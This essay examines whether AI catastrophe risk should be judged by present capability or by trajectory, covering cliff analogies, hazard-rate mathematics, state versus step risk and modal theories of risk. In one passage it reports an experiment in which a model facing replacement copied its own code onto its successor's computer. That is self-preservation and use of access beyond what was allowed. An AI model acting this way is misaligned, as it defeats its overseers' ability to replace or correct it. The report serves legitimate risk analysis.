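# Does the risk of a catastrophe depend on how close one is to it? Judging hazards by their present state or by their path

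## What does a car heading for a cliff show about risk?

Debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often concern how far present systems are from being able to cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over machines. One person says that the danger is low because today's systems are nowhere near capable of this. Another replies that a car half a mile from a cliff is in danger if it is heading for the edge and nobody brakes, even though its passengers are unhurt and the road under them is level.

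The two may agree about everything AI systems can and cannot do at present and still disagree about the danger, because they judge it in different ways. A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as an asteroid, an epidemic or a technology. A risk is the probability of a stated harm within a stated period, given stated evidence. Severity is how bad the harm would be, which is separate from its probability. The first speaker uses present-state reasoning, which means judging a hazard by what it could do now or by how far off the harm is. The reply with the car is an example of trajectory reasoning, which means judging a hazard by where its present path leads and how likely it is to stay on that path.

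### The argument in steps

Without the scenery, the reply runs as follows:

1. The risk of a harm takes in harm that has not happened yet, up to the end of whatever period the speaker has stated.
2. The chance of a future harm depends on direction and speed as well as on position.
3. Two hazards equally far from the harm can therefore carry very different risks.
4. So distance alone does not show that a risk is low.

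A car half a mile from a cliff and heading for it at 30 miles an hour will reach the edge in one minute if it keeps going. A car parked at the same spot with its engine off is just as close to the edge, and so is one driving away from it. Ranking cars by distance can even put their risks in the wrong order, since a car parked ten yards from the edge with its handbrake on may well be safer than the one half a mile back whose driver has a foot on the accelerator.

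Distance from the cliff is good evidence of low risk once something is known about speed. A car 500 miles away will not go over in the next hour, whatever the driver does, but we know this only because we also know roughly how fast cars can go. A speaker who gives the distance and leaves out the speed has not shown that the risk is low.

The conclusion takes away one reason for calling a risk low, and that is all it does. It does not show that the risk is high. A person could accept all four steps and go on to say that the road bends long before the edge, or that the driver is sober and has good brakes. The person could also deny that there is an edge. The analogy simply assumes answers to three questions:

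- **Is there a cliff?** For AI, this asks whether some kind of system that people could really build would cause the catastrophe.
- **Does the car keep going?** Development might continue in the same direction, or it might stall or turn off for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
- **Can it stop in time?** People who see the danger would have to halt or change course early enough, and a moving car needs some length of road to stop in.

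The catastrophe happens only if there is a cliff, the car keeps going and it fails to stop in time. The risk is therefore a product of three probabilities:

risk = P(cliff) × P(keeps going, given a cliff) × P(fails to stop in time, given both)

The risk varies widely with the three probabilities. With invented figures, it is about 73% if each probability is 90%, 12.5% if each is 50%, and 0.1% if each is 10%. The analogy of the car half a mile from the edge is compatible with all of these results because it supplies none of the three probabilities. Moving from "not shown to be low" to "high" requires evidence about AI itself.

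### Russell's bus and Bengio's mountain road

Two prominent AI researchers have published versions of the analogy that differ on these questions. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's most widely used textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a bus driver with all of humanity as passengers. The driver admits to heading for a cliff at full speed but adds, "trust me, we'll run out of gas before we get there".

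The driver accepts that the bus is heading for a cliff, and offers reassurance by predicting that it will stop by itself, not by claiming that it is safe because the edge is some way off. Russell aims the comparison at fellow AI researchers who had begun to deny that their field would ever reach its long-term goal of machines with human-level or greater intelligence. He finds this denial a strange comfort, since the same people are working as hard as they can to reach that goal.

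Russell's evidence against counting on the bus to run out of fuel is a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read the report in *The Times* over breakfast in London the next morning, went for a walk and conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction. The case shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible and that the correction can come within a day, but it does not show how often this happens. Russell's account of AI's history also includes cases in which the bus did run out of fuel, at least for some years. The founders of the field hoped in 1956 for a significant advance in a single summer, and enthusiasm for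 AI collapsed in the late 1960s and again after the boom of the 1980s, both times because the machines were not capable enough. By 1990 his AI course at Berkeley had twenty-five students.

Russell also did not think in 2019 that the edge was close. He wrote that success in AI was not certain and was quite unlikely within the next few years. When the journalist Danny Fortson interviewed him around the time of the book's publication, Russell expected superintelligent machines (machines far more capable than people) within his child's lifetime, which Fortson takes to mean the next 70 or 80 years. Russell added that he was probably wrong. His concern never depended on the edge being close. In that interview he also described the bus as going fast, with no one planning to stop it. Fortson reports Russell's view that people can still turn it around if they change how they design AI and how society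 prepares for it.

The bus analogy does not establish that there is a cliff, so Russell needs a separate argument for that, which he gives briefly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Engineers build AI systems to pursue a fixed objective, but people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. A machine with superhuman abilities that pursued a faulty objective on a global scale would do harm that its designers could not foresee or prevent. In one imagined case that Fortson takes from Russell, people ask a system to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it succeeds through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A reader who finds this argument unconvincing will see no cliff ahead, and Russell himself thinks that a different design, in which the machine remains unsure of what people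 want and keeps asking, would remove much of the danger.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is less sure what lies ahead. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio (2025) asks the reader to imagine driving with loved ones up a new mountain road in thick fog. The road has no signposts or guardrails, and the people in the car may be the first to drive it. They glimpse steep slopes on either side. If they take a bend too fast, they may end up in a ditch or, in the worst case, go over a cliff.

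Nobody in this car knows whether a cliff lies in its path. The driver has not chosen to head for one, and there may be a safe way through. The severity of an accident is also uncertain, whereas on Russell's bus it is known. Speed is dangerous here because the driver cannot see, and on a clear day the same bend at the same speed might be harmless. Bengio's version is therefore easier to defend than Russell's, since the reader has to accept only that the route is unknown and that some of the possible outcomes are very bad. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because fog is a reason to slow down and find out more, but not a reason to think that the car will probably crash.

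Bengio extends the driving metaphor to his own research proposal, Scientist AI, which he describes as headlights and guardrails for the road. The system would explain and predict without trying to please or imitate people, and it could check other AI systems' actions and block the ones that were too risky.

Bengio's account of how he changed his mind is a clear example of trajectory reasoning. He had long believed that human-level AI was decades away, but gave up that belief in January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. He writes that he was worried by how far private laboratories had already come, rather than by the chatbot's abilities. He reasons the same way about later test results. In one experiment, a model that learned it would be replaced copied its code onto the computer where its successor was going to run. Bengio grants that such cases came from controlled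 settings and had no major consequences. Someone judging the hazard by its present state could stop there, but Bengio asks what the same behaviour would lead to in systems with more ability, more autonomy and access to laboratories or the internet. His case depends on whether the behaviour would carry over to such systems.

### Mars and the turbojet

The opposing view has well-known comparisons too, and its main proponents have rarely relied on distance alone. Andrew Ng made the most famous one when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, after teaching AI at Stanford and working on it at Google. Higginbotham (2016) quotes the short version in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." She reports that Ng thought robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about but were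 not even close at the time. He did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one.

In this form the remark seems to judge the danger only by its present state. A longer version appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that the robotics site Robohub picked up in February 2015. There Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to anything that would "turn evil", and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This is a claim about direction. He also put the danger hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. An estimate in years already accounts for the speed of progress, just as "an hour from the cliff", unlike "thirty miles from the cliff", accounts for the speed of the car. The car reply therefore does not refute him, but moves the dispute to his estimate of the time and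 how much confidence anyone could have in it.

Ng's last reason was that he did not know how to work productively on such a remote problem. That is a point about how researchers should use their time, and it could be right even if the risk were considerable. Russell answers that the time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the harm is due, as with an asteroid detected decades ahead. He also thinks Mars is the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. A fairer parallel, he suggests, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. Russell is right about the direction of the effort, but his parallel doesn't answer Ng's other point, that the available methods may not lead there.

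Some people still hold a milder form of Ng's position. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, and says that protective measures will become necessary as systems approach general intelligence. Someone who accepts that the car is moving could still follow this advice, because it is about which work to do first.

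Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the other well-known comparison at a press event in Paris in June 2023. Taylor (2023) reports in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. LeCun had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought it would take many years.

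LeCun's argument rests partly on distance, but his main claim is that engineers make a system safe as they build it and learn how it behaves. He said that an AI system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, adds that LeCun trusted people to test powerful systems thoroughly in closed environments before releasing them. He agreed with the worriers that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were not safe, but predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years for better designs. In terms of the car, LeCun expects the driver to change vehicles on the way and to brake if the new one handles badly.

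The prediction about language models had not come true by early 2026, when LeCun and Manyika, in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), were still discussing their limits as limits of the mainstream approach. LeCun's general position had changed little. He had no doubt that machines would some day match humans in all domains, but he said that current systems did not come close to human or animal intelligence, at least in understanding the physical world and in planning. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he still rejected fears of extinction, calling them "extremely destructive" because of their effect on the mental health of some teenagers. That harm may be real, but it does not affect whether the fears are correct.

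The turbojet is a fair example of a technology that sounded frightening and turned out safe. Whether AI will do the same depends partly on how the turbojet became safe. Russell, replying to a similar argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker, observes that a culture of safety consists of people who point to possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so trusting engineers is no reason to stop asking how a system might fail. It also depends on how much damage an early failure does. When an engine breaks up on a test stand, engineers can examine the wreckage before they build the next one, but Russell told Fortson that a system with global reach might allow no second attempt. If he is right, the turbojet's record is weak evidence that AI will be safe, though it is much stronger evidence if early failures stay small and visible.

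## Is the risk the danger now, or the chance of harm along the way?

A person who calls a risk low may mean that little could go wrong today, or that little is likely to go wrong over the next ten or fifty years. They can be right about today and wrong about the next fifty years. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and how long machines run before they break, has a formula that connects the two kinds of risk.

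The hazard rate, with the symbol h(t), is the chance of the harm per unit of time at time t, if it has not yet happened. If the hazard rate is 0.01% a year, the chance of the harm in the coming month is about a twelfth of 0.01%. Cumulative risk is the chance that the harm happens at some point in a stated period. For an assessment period that starts now and lasts T years,

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

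In this formula, t is the time in years from now, and dt is a very short interval. The integral ∫₀ᵀ adds up the hazard rate over all these intervals from now to the end of the period. The function exp(−x) means e⁻ˣ, where e is about 2.718, and it converts the total into the probability of getting through the period unharmed. Subtracting this probability from 1 gives the probability of harm.

The formula uses an exponential because surviving a period requires surviving every part of it. The chance of surviving one short interval is 1 − h(t)dt, and multiplying these chances over all the intervals gives the exponential. When the total hazard is small, the risk is almost equal to it, so a total of 0.05 gives a risk of 4.9%. A total of 1 gives 63%, and no total gives more than 100%.

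*Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) applies the same mathematics to actual cars. It gives a vehicle an event rate per second, which is higher when the vehicle's situation at that moment is dangerous than when it is harmless. The probability of getting through the next stretch of road without a critical event depends on every situation along the predicted path. For the car half a mile from the cliff at 30 miles an hour, this method would give an event rate close to zero now, but almost no chance of getting through the next two minutes if the predicted path ran straight over the edge.

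### A hazard rate that doubles every year

Suppose the hazard rate of a catastrophe is 0.01% in the first year and doubles every year. It reaches 5.12% in the tenth year, and the ten yearly rates add up to 10.23%, which the formula converts to a ten-year risk of 9.7%. If the rate stayed at 0.01%, the ten-year risk would be 0.1%. The ten-year risk is about a hundred times higher when the rate doubles, even though the first-year risk is the same in both cases.

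One person could put the risk of the doubling hazard at one in ten thousand and another at one in ten, and both could be right, because the first figure is for this year and the second is for the decade. Their disagreement would end once each named a period, unless they disagreed about whether the rate will go on doubling, which they could not settle from this year's rate.

A few years without a catastrophe also would not show whether the rate was doubling or flat. Half of the ten-year risk falls in the tenth year, and almost nine tenths falls in the last three. The cumulative risk after five years is only 0.3%, so those years would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe in either case. People would need some other way to measure the rate to tell the two apart.

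A published model contains a similar gap between the yearly figure and the long-run one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled how technology affects the chance of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, to match a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. In their simulation the rate rises by 2% a year for about 25 years and then falls, because richer societies give up more consumption for safety. It never reaches 0.2% a year, yet the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the future is about 35%. They picked several of the inputs to make the illustration clear, so the 35% is not a forecast. (They also use "cumulative risk" for the integral itself, which is about 0.43 in this case, and not for the probability.)

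### Staying on the path and leaving it

The figure of 10% assumes that the rate doubles every year for ten years. It may not, and the overall risk has to allow for that:

P(harm) = P(stay) × P(harm if stay) + P(leave) × P(harm if leave)

P stands for probability. "Stay" means the hazard keeps to its current path for the whole assessment period, and "leave" means it departs from that path at some point. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the doubling stops after year three and the rate then remains at 0.04%. The ten yearly rates on that path add up to 0.35%, which gives a risk of 0.35%. The overall risk is half of 9.7% plus half of 0.35%, or about 5%.

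A common misuse of the car analogy is to report the 10% as if it were the overall risk. "The car will go over the cliff unless somebody brakes" describes what happens on one path. Anyone who drops the "unless" assumes that P(stay) is 1 without giving a reason. People who dismiss the danger can make the opposite mistake by assuming that somebody will brake and reporting the 0.35%.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, states a condition in its title. Adler points out in his review that the central argument presupposes that somebody builds superintelligence, and that if AI progress tapers out first, superintelligence will not kill anyone. A reader who accepts the whole book would still need the probability that somebody builds superintelligence to state the risk.

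Published estimates of the danger from AI can also differ without contradicting each other, because they assume different things. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance that AI with the wrong goals causes an existential catastrophe in the 21st century at about 10%. By an existential catastrophe he means the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. His overall figure allows for the efforts that people will probably make as the danger grows, and he wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese gave 50% as a very uncertain guess for the case in which somebody had created superintelligence that same year. He thought the figure might be 90% or more if nobody had done any work beforehand on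 giving it the right goals.

The term for leaving the path is easy to forget. The product of three probabilities that gives the chance of the car going over the cliff omits it, and so ignores the chance that a driver who swerves may hit a tree. McAleese argues similarly that delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, which a well-behaved superintelligence might have removed. Whether to count this longer exposure depends on the harm being measured, because it adds to the risk of human extinction but not to the risk of extinction caused by AI.

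A low overall figure can mislead the driver too. If the passengers put the risk at 5% because they think he is as likely as not to brake, that is no reason for him not to brake. His decision should depend on the difference between the 9.7% risk if he doesn't brake and the 0.35% risk if he does.

### State risks and step risks

So far, risk has accumulated over time according to a smooth hazard rate, but some dangers do not work this way. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing these two kinds of risk in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

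Asteroids pose a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, the chance that a large one hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. Nuclear deterrence also poses a state risk. Hellman, who applied engineering risk analysis to it, would accept a failure rate of one in a hundred million a year, which is comparable to the chance of an asteroid impact that causes extinction. At a rate of 1% a year, he says, a child born today would have a less than even chance of living out a normal life without a nuclear war. Over 80 years, that rate gives a 55% chance of war.

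The usual example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI. In McAleese's account, the danger spikes during or just after that event and then probably stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new system has the right goals and enough power to prevent any further catastrophe. The second possibility rests on the strong assumption that one success is enough to provide permanent protection. If several developers built different systems one after another, each would be a separate step, and the risk from a long series of steps would add up much as a state risk does.

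A yearly figure describes a step risk badly. Ord's 10% for the century, spread evenly, comes to about 0.1% a year. An even rate would fairly describe a hazard like an asteroid. If the danger instead lies in a single transition at some time in the century, 0.1% is wrong for every year, because the rate is close to zero until the transition begins, very high while it lasts, and low again afterwards. Sixty uneventful years before the transition would be no evidence of how dangerous it was going to be. A yearly figure also makes it seem that each year of waiting adds another 0.1%, when waiting by itself adds nothing to a step risk.

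A forecaster who does not know when the transition will happen can still calculate a yearly risk of catastrophe, but the same figure can describe different situations. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody makes the transition and a 10% chance that it ends in catastrophe, the hazard rate is 0.2% a year. A 20% yearly chance of a transition with a 1% chance of catastrophe gives the same rate. People facing the first combination would want to make the transition safer before anyone attempted it. People facing the second would have much less time to do that, but also much less to fear from the transition.

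Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, concluded that people should reduce state risks as early as possible, but may want to put off indefinitely any transition that does nothing to reduce them. Superintelligence might reduce state risks, so people have to weigh the risk of creating it against the state risks they would face while waiting. McAleese guesses that a year's delay would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, because of the extra safety research, and add only 0.0001 percentage points of risk from natural hazards. Human-made hazards would add far more, so whether a delay lowers the total risk depends mostly on how large they are.

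According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of remaining in a world without advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of creating it. The guide also reports an objection. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so perhaps something usually destroys a civilisation before it can spread through space. A hostile superintelligence would probably spread through space itself and be just as visible, so the destroyer is more likely to be some other danger that comes before AI. This objection has little force if we see no alien civilisations because life rarely begins, since we are already past that obstacle.

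### Which kind is the cliff?

Going over a cliff is a step risk, because the harm comes from crossing the edge and not from the time spent beside it. A car parked near the edge with its handbrake on is in hardly more danger over a year than over a day. The cliff is a poor example in one respect, though, because people can come through a dangerous transition unharmed, unlike a drive off a high cliff.

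Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he thinks of the precipice in his book's title as "a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey", rather than a cliff that people should pull back from. He imagines people walking along a narrow ledge, with rock rising on one side and a drop on the other. The ledge stands for the dangers of nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and it has a far end. The crossing as a whole is a transition, but the walkers face a state risk for as long as they are on the ledge, so they cannot make themselves safe by stopping halfway.

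Bengio's foggy mountain road fits neither description exactly, because the danger is in the bends and the risk depends on both how far the car drives and how fast it takes each bend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this kind of risk by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of technological development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time spent on a given stretch and multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. If precautions stay the same, the total hazard on that stretch is then multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

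When ζ is 0, the danger is a pure state risk, and driving twice as fast halves the total risk. When ζ is 1, each bend is equally dangerous at any speed, and slowing down only postpones the accident. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Bengio's warning about taking a bend too fast therefore holds only if ζ is greater than 1, which is plausible if going slowly gives people time to learn what lies ahead. In slides on the same work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk.

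In the purest version of this model, the risk is zero when development stops. In the paper's newer abstract (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that standing still is not safe if a risky technology already exists, because further development may supply the protection. Stopping a car keeps it from driving over the edge but does not remove a danger already present where it stopped.

### Does every hazard look large over a long enough period?

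One objection to judging hazards by cumulative risk is that a speaker can make almost any hazard look alarming by choosing a long enough period. A constant hazard rate of 0.01% a year gives a risk of 0.1% over ten years, 1% over a century and 63% over ten thousand years.

The arithmetic is correct for a constant rate, but it does not hold for every hazard. A reader's comment on the essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that assuming constant risk is enough to guarantee extinction eventually. If the rate falls fast enough, the total risk stays limited however long the period. In Ord's example, quoted in *What is existential security?*, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average at a constant risk of 1% a century. If people cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe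 would be above 90%, because the percentages add up to no more than 10%.

When the yearly rate is uncertain, compounding its average overstates the risk over a long period. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to have a rate of 2% a year or to be harmless. The average is 1% a year, which compounds to 63% over a century. The correct answer is 43%, because there is an even chance that the hazard is harmless and will remain so. Each year that passes safely makes it more likely that the hazard is harmless. A comment on Ismam's mathematical model of existential risk makes the same point about Ord's estimates, which already include uncertainty about the rate.

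The remedy is to state the period and have a reason for choosing it. For the car, a sensible period ends when the car has reached the edge or clearly turned away. For a policy, it might run until the next chance to change the policy. The choice can matter a great deal. A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work on existential risk explains that the same danger can be expressed as a risk per century or as a cumulative risk over a much longer interval. Thorstad argues that several mistakes, including how people handle cumulative risk, have led them to overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude.

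### Whose description of the path?

The other objection is that "the current path" has no single meaning. After two years of the doubling example, an observer has seen rates of 0.01% and 0.02%. Doubling fits these figures, and so do several other paths:

| What happens after the first two years | Rate in year ten | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| The rate doubles every year | 5.12% | 9.7% |
| The rate doubles until it reaches 0.16%, then stays there | 0.16% | 1.1% |
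| The rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a year | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| The rate stays at 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Economists who model the danger from AI face the same choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes one model in which consumption grows exponentially but the hazard rate of extinction rises only linearly, and another in which the hazard rate approaches a ceiling however rich the world becomes. In the model with a ceiling, a sufficiently risk-averse planner would accept AI only if the ceiling were very low, no matter how much growth AI brought. No one has observed which of these models, if either, is right.

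People can also disagree about what belongs to the path. Every car on a winding road often points at the verge, but hardly anyone would say it is on course to leave the road, because people count the driver's steering as part of the path. "Developers keep making AI systems more capable" and "developers keep making AI systems more capable and fix the faults they find" might both be true descriptions of the present course of AI, but they lead to different expectations. The car near the cliff can likewise be described as one of the thousands that use that road each year without an accident. Which description to rely on depends on the evidence about this particular driver.

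So anyone who states a risk has to describe the path as well as the period. They need to specify which quantity they assume will keep changing, how fast and for how long, and which human responses the path already includes. Others can then check whether the hazard is still on that path.

Once the speaker has done this, the choice of description matters less than the objection suggests, because it cannot change the overall risk. In the earlier example, "the rate doubles for ten years" had a probability of 50% and a risk of 9.7%. If someone instead defines the current path as "the rate doubles for at least three years", the hazard is certain to stay on the path, and the risk on it is 5%. The overall risk is 5% under either description, as long as the speaker also counts what happens if the hazard leaves the path. A speaker who gives only the risk on the path can make it 5% or 9.7% by describing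 the path differently.

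## Is a catastrophe riskier if less would have to change for it to happen?

Hazard rates and cumulative risk both express risk as a probability. In *Risk* (2015), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that this standard approach is flawed, and that the risk of an event depends on how little would have to be different for it to happen. If he is right, closeness to a catastrophe in this sense, rather than in distance or time, determines the risk.

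### Two bombs with the same odds

Pritchard's main example compares two cases in which an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area and nobody can find it in time. The first bomb will explode only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. The second will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against an explosion are fourteen million to one in each case.

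On the probabilistic account, risk is probability given the evidence, so the two bombs are equally risky. Pritchard finds the first "clearly far more risky" because it would only take a few coloured balls falling in a particular arrangement, which could easily happen. For the second to go off, the horse, the team and the Queen would all have to do something wildly out of character.

Pritchard makes this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A world is close if little would have to change in the actual world to reach it. On his modal account, the risk of an event depends on how close the closest world is in which it happens. This modal closeness differs from closeness in time or space. If the scientist tied the first bomb to a lottery draw fifty years from now, the explosion would be far off in time but just as close modally. A car parked ten yards from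 a cliff, with its handbrake on and a brick under each wheel, is close to the edge in space, but several things would have to change for it to fall.

Modal closeness also depends on how an event compares with the actual course of history, including the future, and not just with the present. A baby has to change enormously to become an adult, but the course of events doesn't have to change for most babies to grow up. Similarly, a catastrophe might require AI systems very unlike today's and still be modally close, if developers are on course to build them.

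Not everyone shares Pritchard's judgement about the bombs. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) asked 105 people in the UK about the two cases. Most judged the risks equal, and about a third judged the second bomb less risky. More than a third said they would prefer to face the second bomb, so some people preferred it without judging it less risky.

Ebert and colleagues also doubt the stipulated odds. A bookmaker offered them 5,000 to 1 on a football result much like the one in the example. If the three events were independent and each had those odds, the odds against the second bomb exploding would be 125 billion to one. A reader who feels safer with the second bomb may not believe the stipulated odds of fourteen million to one, in which case the probabilistic account explains the feeling.

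### What would need explaining

Ebert and colleagues add a third account, which they call normic. On this account, the risk of an event depends on how abnormal it would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal in their sense if it would need a special explanation. A car that fails to start when the driver turns the key needs one, such as a dead battery. Any particular set of lottery numbers is rare but needs none, because some set has to come up. The lottery bomb is therefore riskier than the other bomb on the normic account too.

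They suggest that the everyday word "risk" covers two legitimate notions, one about probability and one about normality, and they do not want the normic account to replace probability. They also suggest that people who seem to reason badly about probability may sometimes be reasoning well about normality.

### One car, two drivers

Suppose that a car is ten miles from a cliff, on a straight road that leads to the edge. At 30 miles an hour it will arrive in twenty minutes if it keeps going. The risk that it goes over depends on the driver and, on two of the three accounts, on what the person judging the risk knows:

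| Account | Driver alert | Driver asleep, passenger knows | Driver asleep, passenger doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Low | High | Low |
| Modal | Low, if he will in fact stop | High | High |
| Normic | Low | High | Low |

On the probabilistic account, the passenger's risk is the chance that an alert driver fails to brake for a visible edge, or that a sleeping driver stays asleep for twenty minutes. If six in ten sleeping drivers would wake in time, the risk with the sleeping driver is 40%.

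On the modal account, a sleeping driver is at greater risk of crashing than an alert one because hardly anything would have to change for him to crash. The alert driver would have to miss what is in front of him, or his brakes would have to fail at the wrong moment. But this verdict is less certain than it seems, because a small blood clot could make the alert driver faint, and it is unclear whether a world with that clot counts as close.

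On the normic account, an alert driver going over the edge would need an explanation, whereas a sleeping driver going over would be explained by the sleep. The normic risk with the sleeping driver is the same whether one sleeper in ten fails to wake or nine in ten, as long as neither outcome would be surprising.

On all three accounts, the car with the sleeping driver is riskier when the passenger knows about him, even though the distance to the edge has not changed. So Pritchard's theory does not support calling the risk low on the grounds that the cliff is ten miles away.

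### The asbestos wall

No world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so on the modal account anything that is true or will happen carries the maximum risk. Ebert and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders whether it contains asbestos. If it does, the modal risk is at its maximum, so a low modal risk implies that there is no asbestos.

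Martin Smith, one of the three, develops this point in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023). "Drill if the risk of asbestos is low" sounds like sensible advice. On the modal account, it means "drill if there is no asbestos in this wall in any close world", and the actual world counts as a close world. So people can follow the advice only if they can tell whether the wall contains asbestos, in which case they don't need it.

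The problem is serious for catastrophes, because people often want to call them unlikely but possible, as when someone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%. On the modal account, that person could correctly call the risk low only if extinction was not going to happen.

Pritchard replied in 2022 that Smith and his co-authors had confused the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. According to *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace 2024), he argued that people with incomplete evidence can reasonably but wrongly judge a risk to be low, as they can misjudge any other objective fact. Smith accepts the distinction but denies that it helps, because a low modal risk implies that there is no asbestos. Anyone with good enough reason to believe that the risk is low must therefore have good enough reason to believe that there is no asbestos, and most people who want to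 know a risk can't rule the harm out. The abstract of Ebert's talk *Varieties of Risk* (2026), which has the same title as the earlier paper, still describes the modal conception as ill-suited to the purposes a notion of risk has to serve.

Smith proposes instead that risk is relative to evidence. O'Sullivan and Mace imagine that the driller has a neighbour with the same kind of house and the same evidence, but that only the driller's wall contains asbestos. The modal risks differ, but both people should take the same precautions, which makes sense if the risk relative to their shared evidence is the same.

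This means that two passengers in a car may give different figures for the risk and both be right. The one in the back may have every reason to think the driver is awake, while the one in the front can see that he is asleep. The people in the car should act on the front passenger's figure, because she has the better evidence. Risk is still not a matter of opinion, since people can be wrong about what their own evidence supports.

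### Is radical change low-risk by definition?

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, an unsigned manuscript on the website of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, raises an objection that concerns AI directly. It argues that some technologies can change the world radically, and gives electricity, cars and AI as possible examples. Because a radically changed world is very unlike the actual one, the manuscript concludes that radical change is low-risk by definition on the modal account. Yet it points out that the history of technology shows people should sometimes expect such change. Those who worry about AI would hardly agree that an existential catastrophe is a low risk just because it would leave the world so different from today's.

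If this objection were correct, the modal account would be purely present-state reasoning. However, the objection seems to misread how Pritchard measures distance. He asks how much would have to change for an event to happen, not how different the world would be afterwards. The lottery bomb would kill many people, yet he counts the explosion as close because it takes only a few coloured balls to set it off. A radical change that will actually happen is also part of the actual world, so its modal risk is maximal.

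The manuscript has a better argument that does not rely on radical change. Suppose two hazards are equally probable and equally severe, but the second is modally more distant and so counts as the smaller risk. Now suppose the second becomes slightly more severe, so that the first has, for example, a one in a thousand chance of killing 100 people and the second has the same chance of killing 110. A planner who still prefers the second because more would have to change for it to happen accepts ten more deaths at the same odds. The manuscript says that such choices would make the world worse over time. This appeal to many choices does not cover extinction, which can happen only once. But even in a single choice, it is hard to see why anyone should accept a worse harm at equal odds.

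The same argument works against using the normic account for decisions, and the account also handles unprecedented events poorly. In *A unified theory of risk*, Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) use the example of dry spaghetti, which breaks into three or more pieces when bent from both ends, a fact that puzzled the physicist Richard Feynman. A person who has broken many strands knows the next one will do the same, but may have no idea why. Because the event calls for an explanation, its normic risk is low, even though the person knows it will happen. An AI catastrophe would certainly call for an explanation too, but we can infer little from that about whether to expect the catastrophe.

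### Small risks that never add up

Ebert and colleagues describe a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 are drawn. The odds against this are roughly a billion to one, so an explosion is about eighty times less probable than with the first lottery bomb. On the modal and normic accounts the two bombs are equally risky, because any combination of numbers could be drawn as easily and as normally as any other. A safety measure that made a disaster eighty times less likely could therefore leave its risk unchanged on these accounts.

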